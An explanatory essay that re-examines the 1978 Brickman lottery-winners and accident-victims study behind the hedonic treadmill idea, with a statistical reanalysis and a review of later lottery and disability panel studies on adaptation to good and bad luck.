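# Brickman's lottery winners and accident victims: the 1978 study behind the hedonic treadmill parable

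## The 1978 interviews and what they found

In 1978 the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published *Lottery winners and accident victims*, a short study of how happy people are after extreme good and bad luck. They compared 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery with 29 people recently paralysed in accidents and a control group of 22 people who had experienced neither. The paper became one of the best-known in the psychology of happiness. Kim and Oswald (2020), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, put its citations at about 3,000. The 1978 findings fall well short of proving that luck makes no lasting difference to happiness, although that is what the paper is known for.

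Happiness here means the number people give when an interviewer asks how happy they are. Researchers who use such ratings usually separate questions about life satisfaction from questions about happiness. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, which the OECD (2025) classes as a reflective assessment. Answers about happiness tend to be closer to a person's current mood or feelings. The 1978 interviewers used the word "happy" but asked people to rate their happiness at this stage of their lives rather than at the moment of the interview, so their question falls between the two.

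Hedonic adaptation is the fading over time of an event's effect on a person's happiness. Few dispute that it happens to some degree. The hedonic treadmill is the far stronger claim that people adapt so completely that changes in circumstances have no lasting effect on their happiness. Brickman and the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed it in 1971, by analogy with smell. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, retell the argument that people's emotions adjust to their circumstances much as people soon stop noticing a scent. In this account, people return to neutral, then chase the next goal in the mistaken belief that it will be different. Many later theorists replaced the neutral point with a set point, the personal level of happiness to which each person returns. Sprangers and Schwartz (2008), in *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related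 quality of life*, note that these theorists usually attribute the set point to genes and stable personality.

These claims all concern what happens to one person over time. The natural way to check them is a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly so that researchers can compare before and after. Brickman and his co-authors instead ran a cross-sectional study, which compares different people at one point in time.

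### Adaptation-level theory

The theory they set out to test came from research on perception. The psychologist Harry Helson had argued in the 1940s that people judge a stimulus against the level of stimulation they are used to, which he called their adaptation level. A lukewarm bath feels hot to someone who has come in from the snow. Applied to happiness, this means that the pleasure a person gets from an experience depends much more on how far it exceeds their adaptation level than on how good it is in itself.

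This creates trouble for a lottery winner in two ways. The first is contrast, in which one extreme experience makes ordinary ones seem better or worse by comparison. A chat with a friend or a decent breakfast seems less enjoyable more or less as soon as the winner can compare it with winning a million dollars. The second is habituation, in which an experience affects a person less as they get used to it. The money buys new pleasures, such as a bigger house, but the winner enjoys them less over time. As a result, the winner ends up with less extra happiness than an outsider would guess.

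The same two processes should comfort accident victims. Small pleasures should seem better than before when compared with the accident (contrast), and the losses should hurt less as the victims get used to them (habituation).

Brickman and his colleagues wrote in the abstract that the two processes would keep a win from raising happiness "as much as might be expected". Winners could be quite a lot happier than everyone else and still fit that prediction, so long as people expected them to be happier still. A few lines later, the prediction is stronger: winners "were not happier than controls", "as predicted". Adaptation-level theory alone gives no reason to expect a difference of exactly zero at any particular date after the win, and the researchers had no figure for what people expected. So even a clean finding of no difference would have supported a stronger claim than the theory they began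 with.

### Study 1: the three groups

The winners had won between $50,000 and $1 million, all within the 18 months before the interview. Fifty-two percent of the winners the researchers approached agreed to take part. The researchers chose controls from the telephone directory who lived in the same areas as the winners, and 41% of these agreed.

The accident victims came from an earlier project, in which Janoff-Bulman and Camille Wortman had interviewed 29 people paralysed in serious accidents. Some had lost the use of their legs, and others the use of all four limbs. Their accidents had happened between one and twelve months earlier, and all were in full-time rehabilitation. The response rate was 85%, much higher than in the other two groups. According to Florida Tech's *Coping with Misfortune*, the project was about blame: what the patients thought had caused the accident, whether they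 held anyone responsible, and how well they were coping.

None of the accident victims had yet gone home to ordinary life with a disability, and some had been injured only weeks earlier. Interviews with them could therefore hardly show whether people adapt to paralysis in the long run.

Interviewers asked everyone to rate, from 0 to 5, how happy they were at the time, how happy they had been before the win or the accident (for controls, six months earlier), and how happy they expected to be in a couple of years. People used the same scale to rate how pleasant they found everyday activities such as talking with a friend, watching television, eating breakfast or hearing a joke. The average of these activity ratings was their score for everyday pleasure.

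| Mean rating, 0 to 5 | Winners (22) | Controls (22) | Accident victims (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past happiness, as recalled | 3.77 | 3.32 | 4.41 |
| Present happiness | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Expected happiness | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.32 |
| Everyday pleasure | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

### What the numbers show

Winners rated their present happiness slightly higher than controls did, at 4.00 against 3.82, but the difference was not statistically significant. The victims, at 2.96, were significantly less happy than the controls. This is the plainest result in the paper and the one people most often leave out when they retell it. Diener and colleagues calculated the gap between victims and controls as about 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how far individual answers spread around their average), which they say most psychologists would call large.

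Brickman and his colleagues softened the finding about the victims by pointing out that their average rating, 2.96, was above the middle of the scale, and that they were not nearly as unhappy as might have been expected. Both points are true, but neither is evidence of adaptation. Diener and colleagues reviewed evidence that most people, in most places, report being happier than neutral, so the controls are a better comparison than the middle of the scale. That the victims were happier than expected may only show that outsiders misjudge how accident victims feel.

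The theory did best on everyday pleasure. Winners scored 0.49 below controls, a significant difference in the direction that contrast predicts. But contrast also predicts that accident victims should enjoy small things more than controls do, and they scored 0.34 lower. That result is hard to interpret because the victims were rating breakfast and television while in a rehabilitation hospital.

Brickman and his colleagues found their contrast effect for victims in memories of the past instead. Victims rated their happiness before the accident at 4.41, the highest rating any group gave anything in the table. The researchers read this as idealisation, and added that it did nothing for the victims' present happiness. They may be right, but contrast can then explain a result in either direction, unless the theorist can say beforehand which comparison people will make. Comparing today with the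 accident should make today look better, and comparing it with an idealised past should make it look worse.

The "past" row also needs care because it records how happy people said they remembered being, not ratings taken before the event. The difference between past and present ratings, a gain of 0.23 points for the winners and a loss of 1.45 for the paralyzed group, is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect of winning or paralysis. The controls had experienced no such event, yet they reported a rise of 0.50 over six months, more than double the winners' apparent gain. Either the controls had an unusually good half-year or people's memories of their past happiness are a poor baseline. The "expected" row records hopes, which were nearly the same in all three groups.

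### Study 2: two rival explanations

A sceptic could explain the winners' results without adaptation. People who buy lottery tickets may take less pleasure in ordinary things than people who don't, even before winning. The controls were chosen from the telephone directory, so many may never have bought a ticket. The interview may also have affected the answers, since someone who knows that the conversation is about the lottery may answer differently from someone who thinks it is about daily life.

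Study 2 tested two other possible explanations for Study 1's results with 86 new people, none of them major winners. It compared ticket buyers with non-buyers, and interviews that mentioned the lottery with interviews that did not. Neither comparison found differences that could explain those results, and Brickman and his colleagues concluded that winning had reduced the winners' everyday pleasure.

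Study 2 was a sensible check, and more than many studies of the time did, but it had limits. With 86 people split evenly, and answers that varied about as much as in Study 1, the comparison would reliably rule out only differences in happiness larger than about half a point. It also covered only the lottery, and no one ran a matching check for the accident victims, who had rated their happiness during an interview about their accident and who was to blame for it. Sprangers and Schwartz describe a "focusing illusion", in which drawing attention to a single circumstance makes people exaggerate its importance, and the order of questions in a questionnaire can be enough to cause it. If that happened here, the victims' rating of 2.96 is somewhat too low.

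### How much 22 winners can tell

For the winners, "not significantly different" means that the researchers could not rule out a true gap of zero. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the one observed if the true gap were zero. If this would happen quite often, zero remains possible, but many other values may be just as hard to rule out. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that this sort of analysis can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

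The published statistics are enough to work out how uncertain the study's results were. For the difference in present happiness between controls and victims, Brickman and his colleagues reported an F value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With only two groups, F is the square of the t statistic. Navarro and Foxcroft, in *On the relationship between ANOVA and the Student t-test*, give an example where a t of −1.307 squares to an F of 1.708. The t statistic is the observed difference divided by its standard error, which is how far such a difference would typically be from the true one in samples of that size. The square root of F therefore gives the size of t, and dividing the observed difference by t gives the standard error. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical trials, describes this procedure in its handbook.

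In the first comparison, between controls and victims, the difference is 0.86. F is a little over 7, so t is about 2.67 and the standard error is 0.86 ÷ 2.67, or 0.32. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true differences consistent with the data. For groups of 22 and 29, the t distribution puts its limits 2.01 standard errors either side of the observed difference. The interval is therefore 0.86 ± 0.65, or roughly 0.2 to 1.5, which excludes zero. The victims were less happy than the controls, but the interval is too wide to show whether the difference was small or large.

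The same F value can be used to estimate the standard error for the winners. A standard error of 0.32 with groups of 22 and 29 implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.14 points. If the winners' answers were about as scattered as everybody else's, the standard error for two groups of 22 is 1.14 × √(1/22 + 1/22), or 0.34, and the multiplier is 2.02.

| Present happiness | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
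|---|---|---|---|
| Controls minus victims | 0.86 | 0.32 | about 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Winners minus controls | 0.18 | 0.34 | about −0.5 to +0.9 |

The second row is the famous result, but its interval is too wide to establish much. It runs from a lottery win making people half a point less happy to making them 0.9 points happier, and 0.9 is as large as the observed gap between the controls and people in hospital with paralysis. The interviews are therefore compatible with the treadmill, but also with a lottery win doing as much good as a paralysing accident does harm.

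The winners would have had to average above 4.5 on a scale that stops at 5 for their extra happiness to be statistically significant. If they were truly half a point happier on average, a study this size would have detected the difference less than 30% of the time. The researchers would have needed more than 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.18 points.

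The p-value for winners against controls is about 0.6. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* describes two simulated experiments with the same p-value, both comparing averages of around 1,000. One has 50 measurements in each group and an interval for the difference from −30 to 50, which is decent evidence that any effect is small. The other has three in each group and an interval from −177 to 277, which is almost no evidence about the effect's size. The p-value alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and readers of the 1978 paper mostly had only the verdict "not significant" to go on.

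Reading a non-significant result as "no difference" is a common mistake that persisted after the 1970s. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles published in ten psychology journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding treated it as a sign that there was no effect. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

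### Caveats and criticisms

Brickman and his colleagues acknowledged that they had interviewed each person at only one point in time, so they could not watch anyone adapt. They also said that the victims' results supported the theory less than the winners' did. The study therefore cannot demonstrate that both groups returned to their earlier level of happiness, which is its best-known use. It did not measure anyone's happiness before the win or the accident, and the victims were significantly less happy than the controls.

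The economist Justin Wolfers criticized the study's small sample in a 2018 New York Times column, which the NZ Herald reprinted. He objected that the researchers attributed the winners' higher score to chance without adding that the same data would fit winners being substantially happier. The interval above supports this objection. It has much less force against the comparison of accident victims with controls, because although a small sample makes real differences hard to detect, that difference was big enough to show up anyway.

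Kim and Oswald also question whether the winners and the controls were comparable. Seven of the winners (32%) had no educational qualifications, compared with four of the controls (18%), and Brickman and his colleagues did not adjust for this statistically. If people with less schooling tend to be less happy, the imbalance would have lowered the winners' average and hidden part of any benefit from winning. But the difference is only three people, and it is probably not the study's main flaw.

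A more serious worry is that the people who agreed to talk may not have been typical. Kim and Oswald suspect that the study "simply had non-representative people who were happy being interviewed". Nearly half the winners and well over half the controls refused, and nobody knows how happy they were. Contented winners might have been more willing to tell their story, or more protective of their privacy. Controls who said yes to a stranger calling from the telephone directory may well have been more cheerful than their neighbours, which would make the winners look less happy by comparison. Any of these biases could shift an average by more than 0.18, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would have had the same problem. Like all such comparisons, this one also assumes that a 4 means the same thing to someone who has been through an extreme event as to someone who has not.

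## Later studies of lottery winners

People who had played the same lottery and lost would have been a better comparison for the 1978 winners than people from the telephone directory. Chance decides which players win, much as it decides which patients in a drug trial get the drug, as Justin Wolfers pointed out in the column the NZ Herald reprinted. With enough people in each group, winners and losers should have been about equally happy before the draw, so if even a single survey after the win finds a difference between them, it is probably due to the money.

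Random prizes also help with the problem that some people stick to the ends or the middle of a rating scale, whatever the question. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) explains that a random draw should spread such habits evenly between winners and losers. But it does not correct for later changes in how people use the scale, such as a new millionaire starting to hold life to a higher standard.

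This holds only among people who had the same chance of winning. A player with ten tickets is about ten times as likely to win as a player with one, and may also be richer, more reckless or more desperate. In *Fortunate Families?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) explain how they account for this in their Swedish data. For Kombilotteriet, a monthly subscription lottery, they match each big winner with up to 100 losers of similar age and sex who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. They have no records of losers for Triss, a scratch-card lottery. But some Triss winners go on television to draw a prize of between 50,000 and 5 million kronor (very roughly $7,000 to $700,000), so the researchers can compare people who drew large prizes with people who drew small ones.

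Few researchers have had data this good. Most have had to look for winners in general household surveys.

### Winners in British and German surveys

In *Money and Mental Wellbeing* (2006), Gardner and Oswald used a British panel study with yearly interviews. Its members reported 137 wins of £1,000 or more between 1998 and 2001. The largest was £117,000, but half were under £2,000, so the typical win was too small to change the winner's life.

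Gardner and Oswald used scores on the General Health Questionnaire (GHQ), which asks twelve questions about things such as sleep, worry, concentration and confidence. Scores run from 0 to 36, with higher scores meaning more strain, and healthy people usually score about 10 to 13. In the year of the win, winners' strain rose by about half a point more than other people's, though with so few winners this could easily be chance. A year later, their strain was barely lower than in the year before the win. The improvement appeared only when Gardner and Oswald compared two years before the win with two years after it. Over that period, winners' strain fell by 1.22 points, while it rose by just under 0.2 among people who had won little or nothing, a difference of 1.4 points with a standard error of 0.5.

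This is a surprisingly big effect for a prize of typically £2,000. Gardner and Oswald put the effect of being widowed at about 5 points, so winning would have to do more than a quarter as much good as losing a spouse does harm. The 95% interval for the effect of winning runs from about 0.4 to 2.4 points, and the lower end is easier to believe. Winners' strain had also dropped in the year before they won, which Gardner and Oswald call a potential concern. A comparison that starts two years before the win counts that drop as part of the benefit. Gardner and Oswald also found no sign that bigger prizes did more good, although 137 wins may have been too few to show it.

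Gardner and Oswald conjecture that winners may save the money at first and feel better once they spend it. Kim and Oswald report that Apouey and Clark found the delayed improvement again in 2015, in a larger sample from the same survey. According to Kim and Oswald, the 2015 study also found that winners had an immediate gain in life satisfaction but less healthy habits, such as smoking more.

The German evidence on timing is inconsistent. Oswald and Winkelmann's *Delay and Deservingness after Winning the Lottery* (2008) reported that winners take almost three years to enjoy their money, and modelled the role of feeling that they deserve it. The life satisfaction figures in the World Database of Happiness give weaker support for a delay. The sample had 198 winners, and prizes of at least €3,633 averaged €31,539. About six months after winning, people with these larger prizes were 0.24 points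 less satisfied than in the year before the win, on a scale from 0 to 10. They were 0.28 points less satisfied after eighteen months and 0.20 points more satisfied in the third year. None of these changes was statistically significant, so the apparent delay may be due to chance.

In *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* (2019), Oswald and Winkelmann studied 617 winners, of whom 342 had won the equivalent of about $2,770 or more, according to Money (2019). This time winning made people more satisfied with both their income and their lives, especially after big wins. How long this lasted is less clear. A reader's outline of the chapter, *Oswald and Winkelmann (2019) on Lottery Wins and Happiness* (2020), reports that income satisfaction rises about as much as it would after a 20% increase in income, then fades within a couple of years. Life satisfaction rises less and follows a similar course. If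 the outline is right, the two German analyses contradict each other, because in the earlier one the benefit took years to appear, while in the later one it faded over about the same period. The later analysis had about three times as many winners and deserves more weight.

### The cost of the tickets

Someone who spends $1,000 on tickets and wins $1,000 is no richer, but a survey that records only winnings will show a $1,000 windfall. Because people who buy more tickets also tend to win more, ignoring ticket spending makes winning look less beneficial than it is. Kim and Oswald call this error lottery-ticket bias.

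Kim and Oswald had new questions added to a monthly survey in Singapore, whose members are mostly aged 50 to 70. Of the 5,626 people in their analysis, 2,940 had bought a ticket in the past year. The average player had spent S$1,687 and won S$353. Kim and Oswald then estimated how well-being varied with the logarithm of winnings among people similar in age, education, employment and other characteristics. They did this with and without adjusting for ticket spending, first for everyone and then for players alone.

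| Coefficient on log winnings | Spending left out | Spending included |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, everyone | −0.0010 | +0.0031 |
| Life satisfaction, players only | +0.0014 | +0.0030 |
| Happiness, everyone | +0.0001 | +0.0062 |
| Happiness, players only | +0.0051 | +0.0063 |

The top row shows their main result. Winnings seem to make no difference to life satisfaction until the regression includes ticket spending. The coefficient on winnings then becomes positive and just about statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.0015.

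Controlling for ticket spending explains only part of this change. The corrected equation for the whole sample also controls for whether a person played at all. Players were slightly less satisfied with life than non-players (3.47 against 3.57 out of 5), and every winner is a player, so including non-players among the losers makes winning look worse. Dropping the non-players, without controlling for ticket spending, moves the coefficient from −0.0010 to +0.0014, more than half of the total change. Most of the problem therefore seems to be the old one of comparing players with people who don't play. The 1978 check on ticket buyers was far too small to detect a gap of 0.1.

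The coefficients are also hard to interpret. Zero has no logarithm, so Kim and Oswald entered 0.00001 dollars for people who had won nothing. Going from nothing to S$1,000 then adds 0.0031 × ln(1,000 ÷ 0.00001), or about 0.06 points of life satisfaction, while going from S$1,000 to S$2,000 adds 0.0031 × ln(2), or about 0.002 points. Most of the estimated effect comes from winning anything at all, and its size depends on the arbitrary choice of 0.00001.

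They also sorted the prizes into bands, which avoids the problem. Compared with winning nothing, a prize of up to S$1,000 was associated with 0.02 extra points of life satisfaction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Prizes between S$5,000 and S$10,000 were associated with a statistically significant 0.26 extra points. The figure for larger prizes was almost the same but not significant, probably because so few people had won that much.

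The Singapore data suggest that winners are better off, but the study is cross-sectional, its largest prize was S$30,000, and people had to remember a year's worth of tickets and winnings. Kim and Oswald also say that ticket spending cannot explain the 1978 result, because the cost of a ticket hardly matters to someone who has won hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### The Dutch street prize

The Dutch Postcode Lottery comes closer to a real experiment. Each week it picks a postcode, which contains 19 households on average, and everyone there with a ticket wins €12,500 per ticket before tax. One of them also wins a BMW, which most winners turn into cash. *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2008) surveyed winning postcodes and nearby losing ones six months after the draws. The winners had received about eight months' income on average.

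The survey avoided some weaknesses of the 1978 interviews. The invitation described it as research on income and spending, and the lottery questions came near the end. Only about a third of households replied, but the rate was almost the same in winning and losing postcodes (32.1% and 33.0%), so winning does not seem to have changed who took part.

Kuhn and colleagues found that winning did not make households happier. The World Database of Happiness gives an average rating of 7.06 for 223 winners and 7.02 for 301 players who had not won. After statistical adjustment the gap was −0.02, but the adjustment included whether people had bought a car after the lottery, which may remove part of the money's effect on their happiness. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the unadjusted gap would run from roughly −0.2 to +0.3. That range makes a large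 gain unlikely, which the 1978 comparison could not do.

Kim and Oswald wonder whether the Dutch prizes did little for happiness because they were fairly small and winners' neighbours often won too. Winning alongside many neighbours does little to make someone richer than the people around them. But if relative position mattered that much, neighbours who missed out should have been less happy, and Kuhn and colleagues found no such effect. They did find that these neighbours were more likely to buy a car.

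The size of the prize is a simpler explanation than adaptation for why these households were about as happy as before. Eight months' income, spread over twenty years, would make a household only about 3% better off each year. Winners spent more on cars, other durable goods and eating out, but most of their other spending showed no detectable change.

### Swedish winners, years later

In a study published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini looked at much larger prizes over a much longer period. They sent a survey to almost 5,000 Swedish lottery players in autumn 2016, according to Stockholm University. The Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that their sample of 3,334 included just over 400 people who had won at least 1.5 million kronor (roughly $210,000). The wins dated from 1994 to 2011, so the winners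 had had five to 22 years to get used to the money.

Large winners, even those who had won more than a decade earlier, were more satisfied with their lives than small winners and losers. This is the strongest evidence against the hedonic treadmill in any of the lottery studies. It does not rule out partial adaptation, because nobody measured these winners' satisfaction in the first year. It may have jumped after the win and then fallen halfway back.

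The researchers also asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10. Winners of large prizes gave slightly higher ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lindqvist guesses that happiness ratings mostly follow mood, while people judge their satisfaction by whether they have what they can reasonably expect from life. The answers about particular parts of life fit this quite well. Winning made people much more satisfied with their finances, but no more satisfied with their health or their relationships with friends and family.

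A significant effect on satisfaction and a non-significant effect on happiness don't establish that the two effects differ, especially when both are in the same direction. Concluding that the money improved satisfaction but did nothing for happiness would repeat the error readers made with the 1978 winners. The Singapore results also fit poorly with a sharp division between satisfaction and mood. Winning had a larger effect there on happiness than on life satisfaction, and the happiness question asked how much of the past 30 days a person had been happy, which is closer to mood than to an overall judgement.

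The Swedish results for mental health make the British ones look more doubtful. Wolfers reports that the Swedish survey found no effect on mental health, although related work by the same researchers found that winners receive fewer prescriptions for mental health drugs. The large Swedish prizes were about sixty times the typical British one. If £2,000 really improved mental health by 1.4 GHQ points, the effect of prizes that large ought to have shown up in the Swedish survey too.

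The researchers told Stockholm University that an unmarried person in Sweden would need to win several million kronor to become as happy as a married one. They added that marriage may not be why married people are happier.

Lottery wins can also affect marriage and divorce. Cesarini and colleagues used official registers to follow Swedish players, a sample of nearly 77,000 according to Dolan (2026) in *Winning the lottery helps men marry, but briefly raises divorce risk*. For unmarried men, each million kronor won raised the chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, or about 30%. Male winners also had more children. For married women, a win of that size nearly doubled the risk of divorce within two years but had no clear effect over ten, perhaps because it hastened some divorces that would have happened anyway. The registers don't record happiness, but they show that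 a windfall can have effects that outlast the excitement of winning. An average across all winners may also hide gains for some and losses for others.

### Why the results differ

| Country | Size of prize | Time since the win | What researchers measured | Result for winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Half under £2,000 | Two years | Mental strain | Better by 1.4 points out of 36 |
| Netherlands | About eight months' income | Six months | Happiness | No detectable change |
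| Germany (2019) | About $2,770 or more for 342 winners | First few years | Life satisfaction | Higher, but may fade |
| Singapore | Mostly small, none above S$30,000 | Up to about a year | Life satisfaction and happiness | Both higher |
| Sweden | At least 1.5 million kronor for about 400 winners | Five to 22 years | Life satisfaction and happiness | Satisfaction higher, happiness uncertain |

Prize size is probably the main reason the studies' results differ. It would explain why the smaller Dutch prizes had an effect too small to detect and the larger Swedish ones had a lasting effect. Within the German and Singaporean samples, bigger prizes also tended to go with bigger benefits. The British result doesn't fit this pattern, since small prizes brought a large benefit, but it rests on 137 wins and a questionable starting year.

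The effect of time since winning is harder to judge because it is difficult to separate from the effect of spending the money. Suppose a German winner spends €5,000 on a kitchen and a trip to Italy, and two years later is no more satisfied than before. The winner may have adapted, or the money may simply be gone. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow people who still have the money and see whether its effect on them shrinks. The Swedish survey comes closest to this. Most of its winners still had a significant part of their prize to benefit from ten years later, and the gain in life satisfaction among the winners surveyed did not disappear.

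The choice of question matters most to defenders of the treadmill, because Brickman and Campbell's original argument was about emotions. A defender could accept that rich winners judge their lives more favourably and still maintain that they feel no better from day to day. The Swedish happiness result is compatible with that view. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask winners of large prizes how they feel at many ordinary moments, and none of these studies did so.

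## People who become disabled, followed over time

Disability is less random than winning a lottery. In the British panel study that Gardner and Oswald used for lottery winners, people who never reported a disability averaged about 5.3 for life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7, while people who reported one every year averaged about 4.3. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found that 61 people in the survey who later became disabled had averaged only 4.8 in the two years beforehand. Perhaps half of the one-point gap was there already, although some of these people's health may have been getting worse before they called themselves disabled.

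A panel study avoids this problem because it recorded people's answers before they became disabled, whereas the 1978 accident victims had to recall how happy they had been. It also doesn't recruit people because they are disabled, and recruiting them that way can affect their answers. In one experiment, patients with Parkinson's disease reported lower life satisfaction when told the study was about Parkinson's than when told it was about the general population.

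### How far satisfaction falls

The psychologist Richard Lucas, who co-wrote *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, published the best-known panel analysis of disability in 2007. His German data covered 39,987 people, of whom 679 became disabled. On average, he followed those 679 for about seven years before the disability began and seven years after. His British data covered 27,406 people, including 272 who became disabled and were interviewed for about three and a half years before and just over five years after.

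Life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the country and the severity of the disability. If satisfaction followed a bell curve, the smallest fall would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 34th percentile, and the largest to about the 10th. Diener and colleagues describe an earlier version of the analysis, in which people officially rated 100% disabled ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their own previous level.

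Lucas found little recovery after people became disabled. Seven years is long enough to detect a fairly slow recovery, and people did recover from other misfortunes in that time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, Lucas and his colleagues found that widows and widowers mostly regained their earlier satisfaction after about seven years.

### How much of it comes back

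Oswald and Powdthavee used the same two surveys and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They counted people as disabled only if they were too ill or disabled to work. Within this group, they classed people who could still do housework, climb stairs, dress themselves and walk for ten minutes as "moderately" disabled, and the rest as "severely" disabled.

The 61 people mentioned above all remained disabled for at least two more years. Their average satisfaction dropped from 4.8 to 3.7 in the year they became disabled, then rose to 4.1 two years later, so they regained a little over a third of what they had lost. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but the rise could easily be (p = 0.29).

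To get a firmer estimate, Oswald and Powdthavee fitted an equation to about 64,000 interviews. Leaving out controls such as age, income and marriage, it was:

satisfaction = a × D + b × P + c × D × P

D is 1 if the person is disabled now and 0 if not, and P is the share of the previous three years they spent disabled. The effect of disability is a for someone newly disabled (P = 0) and a + b + c for someone disabled for all three years (P = 1). For severe disability, the effect was −0.60 at first and −0.600 − 0.055 + 0.249, or about −0.41, after three years, so about a third of the original fall had disappeared. For moderate disability, about half had disappeared.

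These figures underlie their headline estimate of 30% to 50% adaptation. If someone's satisfaction falls by one point, 50% adaptation leaves them 0.5 points worse off, and 30% leaves them 0.7 points worse off. People do recover, but by much less than the full recovery that the hedonic treadmill implies.

The estimate also depends heavily on the method:

| British estimates | Fall at first | Loss after three years | Share recovered |
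|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, fixed effects | 0.41 | 0.20 | 52% |
| Severe, fixed effects | 0.60 | 0.41 | 32% |
| Moderate, fixed effects, people in every wave | 0.35 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Severe, fixed effects, people in every wave | 0.64 | 0.23 | 64% |
| Moderate, random effects | 0.63 | 0.77 | None |
| Severe, random effects | 0.96 | 1.06 | None |

A fixed-effects model compares people only with themselves at other times, while a random-effects model also draws on comparisons between different people. Suppose Anna usually rates her life 6, drops to 5 when she becomes disabled and later climbs to 5.5. Ben goes from 4 to 3 and then to 3.5, so both recover half their loss. But if a researcher compares Anna in her first year of disability with Ben in his fourth, people will seem to become less satisfied the longer they are disabled. A fixed-effects model avoids this mistake by subtracting each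 person's usual level from their ratings.

Oswald and Powdthavee think this is probably why they found adaptation and Lucas did not, since his method was closer to random effects. But it can't be the whole explanation, because they still found some adaptation when they tried the same general kind of model as Lucas on the German data. Only 248 Germans met their criteria for that analysis, compared with 679 in his, so the choice of people may matter as well. They admit they could not resolve all the differences.

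The fixed-effects estimates seem the better guide to how individuals change, but I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

After three years of severe disability, the 95% interval for the remaining loss is from about 0.27 to 0.54 points, which excludes full recovery. For moderate disability, the interval is from almost zero to 0.39 points.

Satisfaction may also rise because people's health improves. Someone who becomes happier after learning to walk again has not adapted to a disability, because they no longer have one. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, compared short-lived and lasting difficulties among more than 3,500 older Europeans who had begun to have trouble with basic daily activities. People whose difficulties were short-lived returned to their earlier level of well-being, while the well-being of those whose difficulties lasted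 recovered much less.

British data from 2009 to 2018 are similar. People with a disability that was both severe and long-lasting were 0.7 to 1.3 points less satisfied, on a seven-point scale, from the first year until seven years later, and showed no sign of returning to their earlier level. Changes in employment or income explained 35% to 41% of the losses that followed disability. A good part of the apparent failure to get used to an impairment may therefore be the continuing effect of losing a job.

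### Recovery after spinal cord injury

Studies of people with spinal cord injuries, whose injuries are closer to those of the 1978 victims, often have more encouraging results. The psychologist Roxane Cohen Silver studied early reactions to disability in her thesis, *Coping with an undesirable life event* (1982). Diener and Diener (1996) report that her patients were very unhappy just after their injuries, but by the third week happiness was the strongest emotion for 58% of them. Diener's later paper with Lucas and Scollon puts the change at two months, which is still fast.

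But Silver's result compares each patient's emotions with one another, and showing adaptation requires comparing them with the same patient's emotions before the injury. Someone can feel more happiness than sadness or anger and still feel much less happiness than they used to. Diener and colleagues cite several reviews that conclude people with spinal cord injuries are less happy than the general population, by a moderate to large amount.

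Studies of depression have a similar limit. In *The Myths of Coping With Loss*, Wortman and Silver (1989) describe a study of 22 patients, assessed from about a month after injury, of whom only five developed a depressive disorder. In another study, ten patients were assessed five days a week throughout their rehabilitation, and none had a full week in which the measures consistently indicated depression. Although the samples were tiny, this is good evidence against the belief that everyone who is paralysed must go through a period of depression. It is weak evidence of whether the patients were as happy as before, since most unhappy people are not clinically depressed. Wortman and Silver were also sceptical that people always recover from a loss.

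*Trajectories of Resilience, Depression, and Anxiety Following Spinal Cord Injury* (Bonanno, Kennedy and colleagues, 2012) reports on a larger sample of 233 patients from six European countries. The patients filled in questionnaires within six weeks of the injury, then at three months, one year and two years. The researchers used a statistical method to group patients whose symptoms followed a similar course, rather than averaging everyone together. More than half had few symptoms of depression throughout. Others started with many symptoms and improved, started fairly well and got worse, or stayed badly depressed for the whole two years. The patterns for anxiety were similar, except that no group remained highly anxious throughout.

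An average would hide these differences. If a group regains half of its lost happiness on average, everyone may have recovered halfway, or half may have recovered completely and the rest not at all. Neither description fits the largest group in this study, whose symptoms were low from the first questionnaire. Bonanno and colleagues had no measurements from before the injury, so they could not tell whether these patients had lost any happiness that a depression questionnaire would miss.

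The patients with few symptoms were more likely to accept the injury and to see it as a challenge. That attitude may have helped them, or it may have come more easily because their injuries caused fewer problems. Personality measured before a disability is more informative because the disability cannot have caused it. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* reports on 11,680 people, 307 of whom became disabled over four years. Their earlier personalities made a significant difference to how much their life satisfaction fell.

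### Why the clinical and panel results differ

Part of the difference may come from what researchers measure. Mood could recover while people continue to judge, reasonably, that their lives have got worse. Oswald and Powdthavee mention a 2005 study by Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues that recorded the moods of kidney dialysis patients as they went about their lives, and found little evidence that they were less happy than healthy people. But when the older people in Kohler and Vanhoutte's newer European study became disabled, their depressive symptoms worsened by 0.27 standard deviations and their life satisfaction by 0.11, so satisfaction doesn't always suffer more than mood. Diener and colleagues left open whether satisfaction adapts more slowly than mood, and the question still seems open.

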